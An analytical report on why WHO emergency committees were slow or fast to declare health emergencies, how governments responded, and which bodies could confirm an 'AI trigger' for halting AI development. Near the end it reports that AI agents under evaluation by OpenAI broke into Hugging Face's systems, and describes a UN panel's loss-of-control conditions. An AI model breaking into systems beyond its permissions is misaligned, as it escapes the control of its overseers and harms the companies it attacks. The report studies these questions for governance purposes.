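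However, this comparison depends on the start date used for mpox in 2024, which is counted here only from the cases in Rwanda. If the count starts with the detection of the new strain in September 2023, the median for the recent group doubles to about 50 days, and the median for all eight events with a start date rises from about 45 to about 65. Recognition times also show no steady trend from one event to the next. H1N1, the first event that any committee considered, has the shortest recognition time in the table, and the longest came ten years later.

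## What made committees slow or fast?

Committees were slow mostly because their members disagreed about how to interpret the legal criteria, and because some members considered whether a declaration would help, though the test in the regulations is whether the outbreak fits a definition. In the Kivu Ebola outbreak, fear of travel and trade bans weighed heavily in their judgment of whether it would help. Missing evidence explains much of the wait before committees first met, but it doesn't explain why some committees were slower than others. Affected governments and earlier criticism of the WHO may also have influenced committees, but this remains conjecture.

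### Kivu, the longest delay

Kivu is the hardest case to explain because several of the usual reasons for delay don't apply. The committee deferred three times even though Ebola was a known disease, doctors had an experimental vaccine, and members received detailed case counts.

The Congolese health ministry notified the WHO on 1 August 2018, according to WHO's *Statement on the October 2018 meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2018). Counting from that date, recognition took 350 days. When the committee first met on 17 October, there had been 216 confirmed or probable cases and 139 deaths, in a conflict zone where responders faced frequent attacks. The WHO rated the risk of spread as very high for the DRC and its region and low for the world. Members advised against a declaration "at this time" and gave no reason that referred to the legal criteria. But they came close to the third part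 of Article 1 when they warned that the situation would probably get much worse without a stronger response, which the entire international community should support.

Lawrence Gostin objected the same day, saying that the high risk of spread justified a declaration (O'Neill Institute, 2018). In February 2019 an international group of health and legal experts called in *The Lancet* for the committee to meet again. They argued that a PHEIC would bring political, financial and technical support (O'Neill Institute, 2019).

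The committee met on 12 April 2019, after transmission had increased in some areas. Members again described the risk of regional spread as very high, but they saw "no added benefit to declaring a PHEIC at this stage", according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019). Added benefit is not one of the criteria in Article 1. The chair, Robert Steffen, said the committee had reached its decision "almost unanimously" (UN's *WHO / EBOLA EMERGENCY COMMITTEE* (2019)).

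By the third meeting, on 14 June, the virus had reached Uganda, and Tedros put the total at 2,108 cases and 1,411 deaths. The committee accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and that the Ugandan cases counted as international spread. But it concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria, because formal recommendations from the WHO would not improve the response. In the same statement, members urged the international community to "step up funding and support".

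The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, explained the reasoning to journalists (WHO, *Emergency Committee press conference*, 2019). In his view, a declaration only lets the WHO share information against an affected state's wishes and issue temporary recommendations, which he wrongly said states have to follow. The DRC and Uganda were already open about their cases, and governments were already following the WHO's advice, so he thought a declaration would add nothing. But it might lead airlines to stop flights and governments to close borders, which would badly damage the Congolese economy.

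He also rejected the idea of declaring an emergency to raise money, calling it "a misuse of the instrument". At the time, the WHO had received less than half of the $98 million it needed for February to July.

Aavitsland's argument is coherent, but it relies on weighing benefits against drawbacks, which is not part of the definition of a PHEIC. Its best legal support is the mention of international traffic in Article 12(4), but that doesn't change the definition. The Lancet's *The politics of PHEIC* (2019) reported that the decision was met "mostly with surprise".

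A month later, a man with Ebola travelled from Beni, the centre of the outbreak, to Goma, a city of about two million people with an international airport. About 15,000 people a day crossed from Goma into Rwanda. Health workers confirmed the diagnosis within an hour of his arrival at a clinic and vaccinated 75 of his contacts. Goma had no further cases by 17 July, when the committee met. The outbreak had by then reached 2,512 confirmed or probable cases. This time the committee found that it met the conditions for a PHEIC because it required a coordinated international response (WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019), 17 July). Tedros declared the emergency the same day, saying that it was "time for the world to take notice" (PAHO's *Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2019)).

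It's hard to find a legal reason for the change. Goma is in the DRC, so the new case was not international spread, unlike the Ugandan cases in June. The WHO's risk ratings were the same as in October 2018. WHO staff told the committee that the virus was spreading less intensely than before, though over a wider area.

Other things had changed by July. A case in a large, well-connected city made wider spread easier to imagine. Money was still short, and the committee now listed the world's failure to provide it among its concerns, though a month earlier its acting chair had refused to treat fundraising as a reason to declare a PHEIC. UN News (2019) reported that the WHO still insisted a PHEIC was "not for fundraising" and knew of no donor that had held back money because one hadn't been declared. The WHO's lawyers also briefed members on the three criteria at the start of the July meeting.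 No such briefing appears in the published accounts of the earlier meetings, though there may have been one. If the briefing was new, it might explain why the committee finally asked whether the outbreak required a coordinated response, rather than whether a declaration would improve it.

### How committees applied the three criteria

Kivu was an extreme case of a common problem. Mullen and colleagues collected 66 statements that committees had issued on nine events by early 2020. For each statement, they recorded which of the three parts of the definition the committee had stated or implied, and in what words. They also recorded other factors, such as mass gatherings or gaps in knowledge. They left out press conferences because what officials explain there depends on what journalists ask.

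Researchers found that committees applied each criterion differently from one event to the next and often failed to explain which criteria an event had met.

| Part of the definition | Events in which committees read it broadly | Events in which committees read it narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary event | H1N1 and Zika, where limited knowledge of the virus counted in favour | MERS and COVID-19, two new viruses that committees had not called extraordinary |
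| Risk of international spread | MERS, where the possibility of spread was enough | Kivu Ebola before June 2019, where a very high regional risk was not |
| Coordinated international response | H1N1, polio and West African Ebola, where a need for coordination was enough | Équateur Ebola, where a good existing response counted against a declaration |

The Zika committee's first statement did not expressly mention any of the three parts, yet Chan declared an emergency that day. Vague criteria therefore don't always cause delay. A committee that wants to act can do so at once, while one with doubts can use the vagueness to justify waiting. This makes the timing unpredictable, which fits the wide range of deliberation times better than consistent delay would.

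A published statement is an incomplete record of a meeting, so some committees may have reasoned more consistently than they wrote. But when the IHR Review Committee interviewed Emergency Committee members for its 2021 report, they described difficulty with these same points. They were unsure what made an event extraordinary, and whether to judge a disease's actual spread or its potential to spread (Ravelo, 2021, *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies*). Mullen and colleagues think the regulations are clear that potential spread counts, since waiting for a disease to cross borders would defeat the purpose of rules meant to prevent that.

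A 2025 paper in *BMC Public Health*, *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, extended this work to 101 statements on ten events from April 2009 to November 2023. One researcher coded each statement by hand, without a fixed list of categories, and the whole team then agreed on the main themes. The study confirmed the inconsistency and found two changes since COVID-19.

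Committees now explain themselves at greater length. Their statements averaged 1,020 words before the pandemic and 2,992 since, and the later ones usually include data on the disease and an account of the discussion. Committees have also begun to justify their advice under the three criteria. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three in substance, but the statement that ended the mpox emergency in May 2023 had no comparable discussion. The COVID-19 committee once kept its emergency in place partly to "maintain global attention", which is not one of the criteria.

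The two studies coded the first H1N1 statement differently. Mullen and colleagues recorded that the committee considered the event extraordinary, while the later study found no explicit mention of the word. Coding short official texts involves judgement, and the two teams probably differed in how they treated what a committee implied.

Committees that explained their reasoning more fully have not clearly decided faster. The 2022 mpox committee gave the fullest account of its reasoning up to that point, yet its deliberation time was 30 days. At the third mpox meeting, some members said that the criteria were not adequate for an informed decision. Writing down the reasons makes a disagreement visible, but members also need a common standard to settle it.

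### Missing evidence

Missing evidence is a good explanation for the wait before committees first met, because it takes time to find out what a disease is and how it spreads.

Once a committee meets, it may treat a lack of evidence as a reason to declare an emergency or as a reason to wait. The H1N1 committee advised a declaration at its first meeting, although it wanted more information and the WHO's pandemic scale at the time did not yet recognize human-to-human spread of the virus. The Zika committee also treated gaps in knowledge as a reason to act. The MERS committee gave the lack of proven human-to-human transmission as a reason not to declare. In January 2020, half the COVID-19 committee wanted to wait even though the virus was known to pass between people. In May 2026, Tedros treated uncertainty about the size of the Ebola epidemic as a reason to declare (UN News' *Ebola outbreak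 in Central Africa declared a ‘Public Health Emergency’* (2026)).

So the amount of evidence matters less than which side has the burden of proof. The regulations do not assign that burden, and committees have placed it sometimes on the case for declaring an emergency and sometimes on the case against.

### The yes-or-no choice

The COVID-19 committee complained about the all-or-nothing emergency status in January 2020, and Tedros later asked for intermediate levels. A member who thinks an outbreak is serious but short of an emergency cannot express that view in the formal result. The complaint is believable for borderline events, and members made it while the decision was still open.

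However, every committee has had to choose between yes and no, including those for H1N1, Zika and the 2024 mpox outbreak, and in those three cases the declaration came on the day the committee first met. The binary status can slow a decision, but only when something else has already made it hard.

### Fear of travel and trade bans

Aavitsland, who attended the June 2019 meeting, named airline cancellations and border closures as reasons for the committee's advice against declaring an emergency. Mullen and colleagues see a similar reluctance in other recent committees.

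The fear is reasonable, because within days of the May 2026 Ebola declaration, the United States barred travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days, as Reza Khabook reported in Völkerrechtsblog. Tedros had urged governments not to close their borders, and his declaration had not covered South Sudan. It isn't possible to say how much the declaration contributed, since governments might have acted on the epidemic alone.

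In July 2019 the Kivu committee again discussed the harm a declaration might do, but this time it advised a declaration and tried to limit the harm by recommending that no country close its borders or restrict travel and trade. Fear of bans seems to delay a declaration mainly when members also believe that declaring an emergency would achieve little.

### Pressure from affected states

Affected governments have a motive to oppose a declaration, and they can do so because their officials address the committee. In June 2019 a journalist asked Aavitsland what concerns Congolese and Ugandan officials had expressed about a PHEIC. He replied that they had briefed the committee "on their concerns and on several issues", but declined to give details.

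Members who worried about the Congolese economy may have picked up that worry from Congolese officials or come to it on their own, and they would have given the same public reasons either way. The 2025 study cites other researchers who argue that politics clearly drives these decisions, but a method based on published statements can't detect private pressure. Tedros's trip to Beijing in January 2020 raises the same difficulty. Pressure is plausible in several events, but there is no proof that it delayed a declaration in any of them.

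### The search for consensus

According to Aavitsland, Emergency Committees don't vote. Members discuss the event, draft a statement and agree on it collectively. A few determined opponents could therefore, in theory, hold up a declaration that most members want. However, the 2025 study says the WHO has previously indicated that votes are part of the process, which conflicts with Aavitsland's account and with what Tedros said in 2022.

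The known counts don't show a majority in favor of a declaration being blocked. The Kivu committee almost unanimously opposed a declaration in April 2019, the COVID-19 committee was evenly split, and most members of the 2022 mpox committee opposed a declaration at both meetings. A majority may have been blocked at the Kivu meetings in October 2018 and June 2019, whose counts are unknown. Aavitsland acknowledged "differing views" in June, but when Helen Branswell asked how much opposition there had been, he did not say.

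Deciding by consensus also hides disagreement. If the WHO had published a count of members' views in June 2019, outsiders would have known whether the committee was one or two members short of a declaration.

### The memory of earlier criticism

Critics accused the WHO of overreacting to H1N1 in 2009 and of reacting too late to Ebola in West Africa in 2014. The first criticism might have made it hesitate over MERS, and the second might have made it hurry over Zika.

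Those two events fit this pattern, but others do not. Chan declared the polio emergency in May 2014 after a single meeting, even though the criticism over H1N1 was still fairly recent. After West Africa, committees advised against a declaration for yellow fever in 2016. They also deferred one three times over Kivu, even though it was another Ebola outbreak and the lesson about lateness should have been strongest there. With so few events, one can explain almost any decision as a reaction to some past embarrassment.

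The only past experience that members mentioned was the harm that followed earlier declarations. In June 2019 Aavitsland referred to the restrictions that had followed earlier emergencies, and in July the committee asked governments to learn from the harmful side effects of the 2014 declaration. Both remarks reflect the fear of bans.

### Clearer criteria and published reasons

Mullen and colleagues recommend that the WHO write guidelines on how to interpret each of the three criteria, and that every committee statement give the evidence for and against each one. They also recommend training members in the regulations and adding experts in global health law, whom committees had lacked. Members would not consider the political and social effects of a declaration, and the WHO would address unjustified travel bans separately.

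The last proposal is the hardest to follow, because a doctor who expects a declaration to cut off flights carrying vaccines will struggle to ignore that effect. But the committee still does not need to include the effects of a declaration in its advice, because the Director-General can consider them afterwards.

The 2025 study suggests lowering the bar for an ordinary PHEIC to an "unusual or unexpected" event and keeping "extraordinary" for the new pandemic emergency. States would have to amend the regulations again to do this. The study's other main proposal, clearer information on how committees reach decisions and resolve disagreements, needs no amendment. Publishing the number of members on each side would be a simple start. Leaving out names would largely avoid the usual concern about governments pressuring individual members.

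### An intermediate alert

In 2021, the IHR Review Committee considered an alert level below the PHEIC. According to Ravelo, the committee thought governments could then prepare in proportion to the risk, money might arrive earlier, and affected states might report more openly if an alert did not bring travel restrictions.

The Review Committee still decided against an intermediate alert. Governments that ignore the WHO's present advice might ignore the new alert too, and another level would complicate an already difficult assessment. A lower level could also mislead people about a regional outbreak that needs global attention. According to WHO slides on the proposal, nobody had settled whether an Emergency Committee or the Director-General would issue the alert, or how it would differ from the WHO's existing outbreak notices. The Review Committee preferred that the WHO publish its rapid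 risk assessments more assertively, perhaps as a "World Alert and Response Notice", with advice for governments.

A middle alert level could also slow declarations, because a divided committee would be tempted to choose it as a compromise. In January 2020, that compromise would have given governments a useful formal warning on 22 or 23 January, but the members who wanted to wait might then have felt less need to meet again a week later.

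The Global Strategy Lab's *Who Has the Power to Declare a Global Health Emergency* discusses regional bodies such as the Africa CDC as another route to an early alert. They can warn their own regions without waiting for the WHO, but this does not speed up the global decision.

### Earlier declarations, and what false alarms cost

In a New Zealand public health briefing, Matt Boyd compares a PHEIC to a fire alarm. An alarm that never misses a fire must sometimes sound when there is none, and people accept this because someone can check the building and switch the alarm off. His example of a false alarm that did little harm is Auckland, which locked down for three days in February 2021 over three cases of COVID-19 and then reopened. He argues that there was a strong case for calling the committee as early as 1 January 2020 and declaring an emergency immediately. He also wants a "traffic light"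 system and a separate label for outbreaks that carry a catastrophic risk.

International emergencies are harder to end. The H1N1 emergency lasted more than 15 months and the first mpox emergency almost ten. The WHO also can't cancel the border closures that governments impose. These closures mostly harm the affected country, and other countries learn that reporting an outbreak will hurt them. Khabook thinks the bans of 2026 could discourage open reporting in future. The Review Committee supported precaution when a new disease appears, but wanted the measures to stay proportionate to the threat.

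If several declared emergencies turn out to be minor, health ministers may also find it harder to get money and attention for the next one. This effect is hard to measure with only nine declarations, but the risk is a reasonable argument for letting experts question the evidence before the Director-General acts.

The number of false alarms a faster system would produce depends on its threshold. If Directors-General had declared an emergency at the first meeting for each of the 11 events that went to a committee before any declaration, they would have saved a total of 311 days across the three deferred events. They would also have made three more declarations, for MERS, yellow fever and Ebola in Équateur, of which at least the yellow fever one would have been defensible. That is a modest number of false alarms for a large gain, though most of the gain comes from Kivu.

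Declaring an emergency on the first reports would cause far more false alarms. On 1 January 2020 the WHO knew only of a small cluster of pneumonia cases in one city, and such reports are common. Judging by the number of WHO outbreak notices from 2010 to 2014, a rule sensitive enough to catch COVID-19 on that day could have led to an emergency declaration every month.

Committees also don't need months to get the benefits of deliberation. Three of the four Kivu meetings lasted four to four and a half hours, long enough for members to hear the evidence and challenge it. The rest of the nine months was time between meetings.

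## How soon did governments act after a declaration?

After Tedros declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, most governments outside Asia took about six weeks to impose broad measures. After he declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May 2026, the United States barred many travellers the next day, against the WHO's advice. Governments were legally free to wait or to go against the advice, because the recommendations that come with a declaration are not binding.

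Recognition time doesn't include the time governments take to act. The WHO took 30 days to recognize COVID-19 as an emergency. Another 41 days passed before Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, the week many Western governments finally acted. The committee's 8-day deferral accounts for about a ninth of those 71 days.

### From 30 January to mid-March 2020

The WHO's first requests were fairly modest. In WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020), Tedros advised all countries to actively look for cases, isolate patients, trace their contacts and share their data. The committee did not recommend any restrictions on travel or trade. It thought countries could still interrupt the spread and mentioned social distancing as one of the means, but the list of measures for all countries did not include social distancing, school closures or bans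 on gatherings.

The table shows when some governments took broad measures. The dates come from the Independent Panel, Clift, and *Policy disparities in response to the first wave of COVID-19*, which compares China and Germany.

| Government | Measure | Date in 2020 | Days after the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Locks down Wuhan | 23 January | 7 days before |
| Italy | Locks down the whole country | 9 March | 39 |
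| United Kingdom | Launches its strategy against the disease | 12 March | 42 |
| Germany | States begin to close schools | 12 March | 42 |
| United States | Declares a national emergency | 13 March | 43 |
| At least 16 countries, including Canada, France and Spain | Announce lockdowns of varying strictness | Week after 11 March | 41–48 |

Most of these countries are in Europe or North America, and some had taken smaller steps earlier, such as screening arrivals. Fernandez de Cordoba Farini, who researches warning systems at University College London, gives a similar figure for a wider group in *Preparedness efforts for health threats*. She writes that most countries outside Asia ignored the declaration for up to six weeks.

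The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and gave two reasons for the inaction. Governments didn't appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and while the danger remained uncertain, "wait and see" looked cheaper than acting. The second reason is a reasonable argument for delaying a lockdown, which has large and immediate costs, but a poor one for neglecting testing and contact tracing, which cost far less and which the WHO had explicitly recommended.

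Low case counts made waiting look safer than it was. On 4 February Tedros told governments that 24 countries outside China had 176 cases between them. But health services were mainly testing people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan, so they were bound to miss most local infections. Governments that waited for evidence of local spread were unlikely to get it from this testing.

Some countries did act early. The Panel reviewed 28 countries, chosen to include the best, worst and median death rates. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam all tried aggressively to contain the virus, and countries that moved early fared much better than those that waited. According to Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021), the Panel treated the low death tolls in several countries that acted right after the declaration as evidence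 that the pandemic was preventable.

That is good evidence for acting early, but it doesn't show that the declaration caused anyone to act. The 2003 SARS epidemic had led several Asian governments to set up clear chains of command for outbreaks, and a handful of countries began responding before they had a confirmed case. Governments this well prepared might have acted on the news from Wuhan alone.

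### Why the word "pandemic" drew more response

On 11 March, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, Tedros described COVID-19 as a pandemic. The international health emergency declared in January was already in force. The regulations at the time did not use the word "pandemic", so his announcement created no new duties for governments or powers for the WHO.

The most likely explanation for the stronger response is that people understood the word "pandemic." Clift notes that very few members of the public knew what a PHEIC was, whereas "pandemic" reminded them of the influenza of 1918. The WHO had hesitated to use the word because, in influenza planning, it traditionally marked the point at which governments stop trying to contain a disease and only try to reduce its effects. WHO officials feared that governments would give up on containment, so Tedros insisted in the same announcement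 that every country could still change the course of the pandemic.

At least 16 countries announced lockdowns within a week of the WHO's announcement, which fits the idea that the word mattered. When President Donald Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, he mentioned the announcement in passing. But Italy and Greece had locked down before it, and Italy's decision may have influenced other European governments at least as much as the WHO did. The virus was also visibly spreading by then in many of the countries that locked down afterwards. Clift accepts that nobody can prove the announcement caused the lockdowns, though he finds it hard to believe it had no effect. It may have brought some decisions forward by a few days, but the growing number of patients would soon have forced them anyway.

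The 2024 amendments have since given the word "pandemic" a legal meaning by creating a new category called a pandemic emergency. Tedros has not yet declared one, so nobody knows whether governments will act faster in response to the name.

### What studies of earlier action can show

*China's Fight Against COVID-19* reviews two studies of how China's public health measures and their timing affected the epidemic. Yang and colleagues put data on population movements and reported cases into a standard epidemic model, and estimated that delaying the measures by five more days would have roughly tripled the size of the epidemic. Lai and colleagues, also using a model, estimated that without travel limits, isolation, distancing and similar measures, China would have had 67 times as many cases by 29 February 2020. That comparison is extreme, because people usually become more careful when they see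 others falling ill, even if the government does nothing.

Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Proactive Social Distancing on COVID-19 Outbreaks in 58 Cities, China*, studied how quickly cities contained the virus after introducing strict distancing. Each day of delay in starting it postponed containment by 2.41 days (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 3.86). The true figure is probably more than one day, though the interval just includes one. Cities that acted quickly may also have had better hospitals or more competent officials, which would have helped them contain the virus too.

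If these results apply to the committee's 8-day deferral, an epidemic that triples every 5 days would grow almost sixfold in that time. By Du and colleagues' estimate, a delay of that length would postpone containment by about 19 days (range 8 to 31).

Both calculations assume that a declaration 8 days earlier would have led to public health measures 8 days earlier, but none of these studies tested that. The review *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* found 22 suitable studies using data from China. Six examined distancing or lockdowns, one examined school closures, and 15 examined combinations of measures. They measured the effects of government limits on contact between people, and a WHO declaration does not itself impose such limits.

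The Chinese data are especially unsuitable for this purpose. China locked down Wuhan a week before the declaration, so its government did not need a PHEIC to act.

For other countries, the benefit of an earlier declaration depends on what made them act. If a government always needed six weeks to respond to a declaration, then a declaration on 22 January would have brought its measures forward by 8 days. If it acted only when its own hospitals began to fill, the earlier date would have changed nothing. The Independent Panel's account suggests that most countries were closer to the second case, since many acted only after they had widespread local cases or desperately ill patients. The few governments ready to respond at once would have gained the most from an earlier declaration.

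Even where a declaration prompts action, modelling the effect of earlier measures requires assuming that people would have complied just as readily before they could see the danger. A lockdown ordered when a country has ten known cases may meet much more resistance than one ordered when it has ten thousand.

### Travel bans after the Ebola declaration of 2026

In 2026 some governments acted within days, but they imposed the travel bans that Tedros had advised against. He argued in a WHO statement on 17 May that such measures push people towards unmonitored border crossings and obstruct aid delivery. WHO repeated the advice against suspending flights or refusing entry in its formal recommendations of 22 May.

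The American dates below come from two 2026 documents by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *Order* and *Statement*. The other dates come from MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*.

| Date in May 2026 | Government | Measure | Days after the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | United States | Bars foreign nationals who were in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the past 21 days | 1 |
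| 19 May | Jordan | Suspends entry from the DRC and Uganda | 2 |
| 19 May | Bahrain | Suspends entry of foreigners arriving from all three countries for 30 days | 2 |
| 22 May | United States | Extends its ban to permanent residents | 5 |
| 26 May | Bahamas | Bars residents of all three countries for 30 days | 9 |
| 27 May | Canada | Bars residents of all three countries for 90 days | 10 |
| 27 May | Uganda | Closes its border with the DRC for four weeks, except for aid, security and cargo | 10 |

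MyJoyOnline attributes these measures to the declaration, which is plausible, but the US government had other reasons to act quickly. At least six Americans in the DRC had been exposed to the virus, according to HealthDay's *Ebola Outbreaks in Africa Trigger Global Health Emergency, U.S. Travel Warnings* (2026). The US had also left the WHO, unlike the other governments in the table, and so may have been more willing to disregard its advice. Some authorities did follow the WHO's advice. A European Union committee decided that travellers from the DRC and Uganda did not even need screening on arrival.

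The bans were hard to remove once in place. On 30 May, Tedros asked governments to reconsider them (Tasamba, *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*, 2026). In July, the US government went further and made Americans leaving the DRC wait 21 days before flying home (Xinhua, *U.S. renews Ebola travel rules for citizens leaving DR Congo*, 2026). Its November order runs until 10 December (Hindustan Times, *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders*, 2026), and Canada has extended its ban to 25 February 2027 (CityNews, *Canada extends Ebola travel rules for 90 days as outbreak rages on*, 2026). By the time of these extensions, the epidemic had passed 12,000 cases, so both governments had a stronger argument for their bans than they did in May.

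Governments had some reason to doubt the WHO's advice on travel. In 2020 it had also recommended against restrictions, and according to Reuters (2021), the Independent Panel later counted the failure to impose them among the crucial flaws of the early response. That lesson applies less easily to Ebola, because screening travellers and tracing contacts work much better against it. Ebola spreads mainly through contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill, while the coronavirus spreads through the air, often from people who feel well.

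Kenya's first case, in October, shows the limits of both screening and bans on foreigners. The country had screened more than 652,000 arriving travellers since May, according to Radio Generation's *WHO warns countries against travel, trade bans over Ebola cases* (2026). A man who had fallen ill in the DRC still reached Nairobi through Uganda. He was a Kenyan citizen returning home, so a ban on foreigners, like the first American one, would not have stopped him.

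### Why the WHO could not stop the bans

The regulations leave states free to ignore temporary recommendations, and Article 43 expressly allows them to adopt stricter measures of their own. Reza Khabook explains in Völkerrechtsblog that these measures must be based on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonable alternatives would.

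A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them by more than 24 hours, must send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours of doing so. The WHO reviews the reasons and shares them with other states. Khabook writes that the state must revise or remove a measure the WHO finds unjustified, but in its January 2020 statement the WHO wrote only that it "may request countries to reconsider". Neither account mentions a penalty for refusing.

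Khabook thinks the blanket bans of 2026 fit badly with Article 43, and he is probably right about those in May. The US ban initially exempted US citizens, who could carry the virus as easily as anyone else. It also covered South Sudan, which had no confirmed case, though the country borders Ituri and the WHO considered the DRC's neighbours to be at high risk. Even if the bans had clearly breached Article 43, the WHO could have done little except ask again. Tedros did so after Kenya reported its case, saying that transparency "should be rewarded, not punished" (allAfrica's *Kenya*).

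### Declarations in national law

The main counterargument is that a declaration can matter a great deal without binding anyone. Khabook cites research on COVID-19 which found that governments routinely invoked the PHEIC in executive decrees and used it to justify restrictions. National courts considered it when they judged whether those restrictions were lawful and proportionate. A minister who wants to close schools is in a stronger position if the WHO has already declared an emergency.

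This effect is real, but it helps governments that have already decided to act and doesn't show that they decided any sooner. The same authority can also support measures the WHO opposes, because a court that accepts the emergency may be more willing to accept a travel ban. A government also doesn't necessarily need a declaration. For example, the CDC based its entry ban on the US Public Health Service Act.

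In 2026 the WHO tried to connect its declaration more directly to national law. On 22 May it recommended that the DRC and Uganda declare the epidemic an emergency under their own laws, where appropriate. It also recommended that neighbouring countries treat even a single suspected case as an emergency and investigate it within 24 hours. These recommendations are not binding either, but they give a health minister something specific to put to the cabinet.

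### What a declaration reliably starts

A declaration reliably starts the WHO's own procedures. The Director-General issues advice, and the committee meets again to review it. The WHO also asks for more information. In May 2026 it asked the DRC and Uganda to report cases daily, and it asked all states to report any travel measures they took and to describe their progress quarterly.

Money and supplies often follow a declaration, but the amount is unpredictable. After the 2026 declaration, the European Union provided €15 million in humanitarian funding and flew in 100 tonnes of supplies. Germany pledged about €160 million in broader development aid to the DRC and Uganda over two years. Khabook reports that responders still had less than they needed.

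A declaration does not reliably make governments impose disruptive measures at home, or stop them from restricting travel from abroad. Governments may have acted slowly in 2020 because lockdowns hurt their own voters and businesses, and quickly in 2026 because entry bans fall mostly on foreigners. But two emergencies are weak evidence for a general rule, and governments may also have moved quickly in 2026 because Ebola was already familiar and frightening when Tedros declared the emergency.

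## Which international bodies could confirm an AI trigger, and how would they decide?

No international body has the job of confirming an AI trigger and starting a halt. The European Union comes closest. It has a panel of independent experts that can formally warn the European Commission about a dangerous model, but the Commission's strongest response is to have the model taken off the EU market. A UN panel assesses the risks of AI but has no power to act on its findings. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but have not said publicly which incidents count.

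### Could an existing institution order a halt?

The UN Security Council could legally confirm an AI trigger. Under the UN Charter, it can impose measures on every member state once it finds a threat to the peace, and it decides for itself what counts as one. A decision needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, are both permanent members of the Security Council. They have the most to lose from a halt, and either could veto it, whereas an affected state cannot veto a PHEIC. The United States probably would do so at present, since President Trump has said that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A serious incident could change his mind, but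 if both governments wanted a halt, they could stop their own companies without the Council.

The WHO could act only on AI's consequences for health. The Director-General could declare a PHEIC over an outbreak that someone had caused with the help of AI, but not over a model's alarming test results alone, because a PHEIC must involve disease.

### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models (those that can do many different tasks). The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission says the panel has 60 members. They serve renewable two-year terms, may not work for an AI provider, and must declare their interests publicly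 (Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*).

Under Article 90 of the Act, reproduced in the European Union's *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that the model meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with systemic risk. Those conditions concern how capable the model is, and Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform.

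"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, so a member of the EU panel can vote for an alert without claiming that the danger is proven. The risk must still be "concrete" and "identifiable", so a general worry about a powerful model would not be enough. By contrast, the IHR leave open whether missing evidence counts for or against a declaration, and Emergency Committees had to work that out themselves.

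The European Union's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to support an alert. With 60 members, that is 31. Because the rule refers to the panel's members, abstaining or missing the vote seems to have the same effect as voting no. The European Union says it requires a majority because of the possible implications of an alert for the model's provider.

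Majority voting is clearer than the WHO's search for agreement, but it would not have changed the advice on COVID-19 in January 2020 or on mpox in July 2022, because neither committee had a majority in favour of a declaration. The EU's lower standard of proof might have done more to persuade members who were waiting for confirmation.

To get evidence that a company has not published, the panel has to ask the Commission to request it from the provider, under rules that the European Union (2025) adopted for the panel. After an alert, the Commission must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. It "may" then use its powers to assess the matter, but it does not have to. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Article 90 sets no deadline for the panel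 or for the Commission.

In the EU, as at the WHO, experts advise and an executive decides. But the EU panel is permanent and can issue an alert on its own initiative. At the WHO, most of the delay usually came before the Director-General convened a committee, and a standing panel could avoid much of that wait. Unlike a PHEIC, the Commission's measures can also bind a company.

They still fall well short of a halt, because a company that withdrew its model from the EU could keep using it internally and train a more capable one in another country.

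### The UN panel's finding on the Hugging Face breach

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts come from all regions of the world, and its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel assesses research for governments and does not prescribe policy.

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came close to confirming something like an AI trigger. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about ten weeks later the panel published a brief on the breach. The brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous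 AI system. Yoshua Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

If a treaty had defined an AI trigger as an incident with those three features, the brief would have been very close to a formal finding. Without such a treaty, it had no legal consequences. The panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. That caution is sensible in a scientific assessment, but a panel whose findings could start a halt would have to answer yes or no. Companies and governments would also put its members under much more pressure.

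The panel had written in its preliminary report of 1 July that governments want solid evidence before they regulate AI, but may lose the chance to prevent the harm if they wait for it (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The Emergency Committees faced the same problem.

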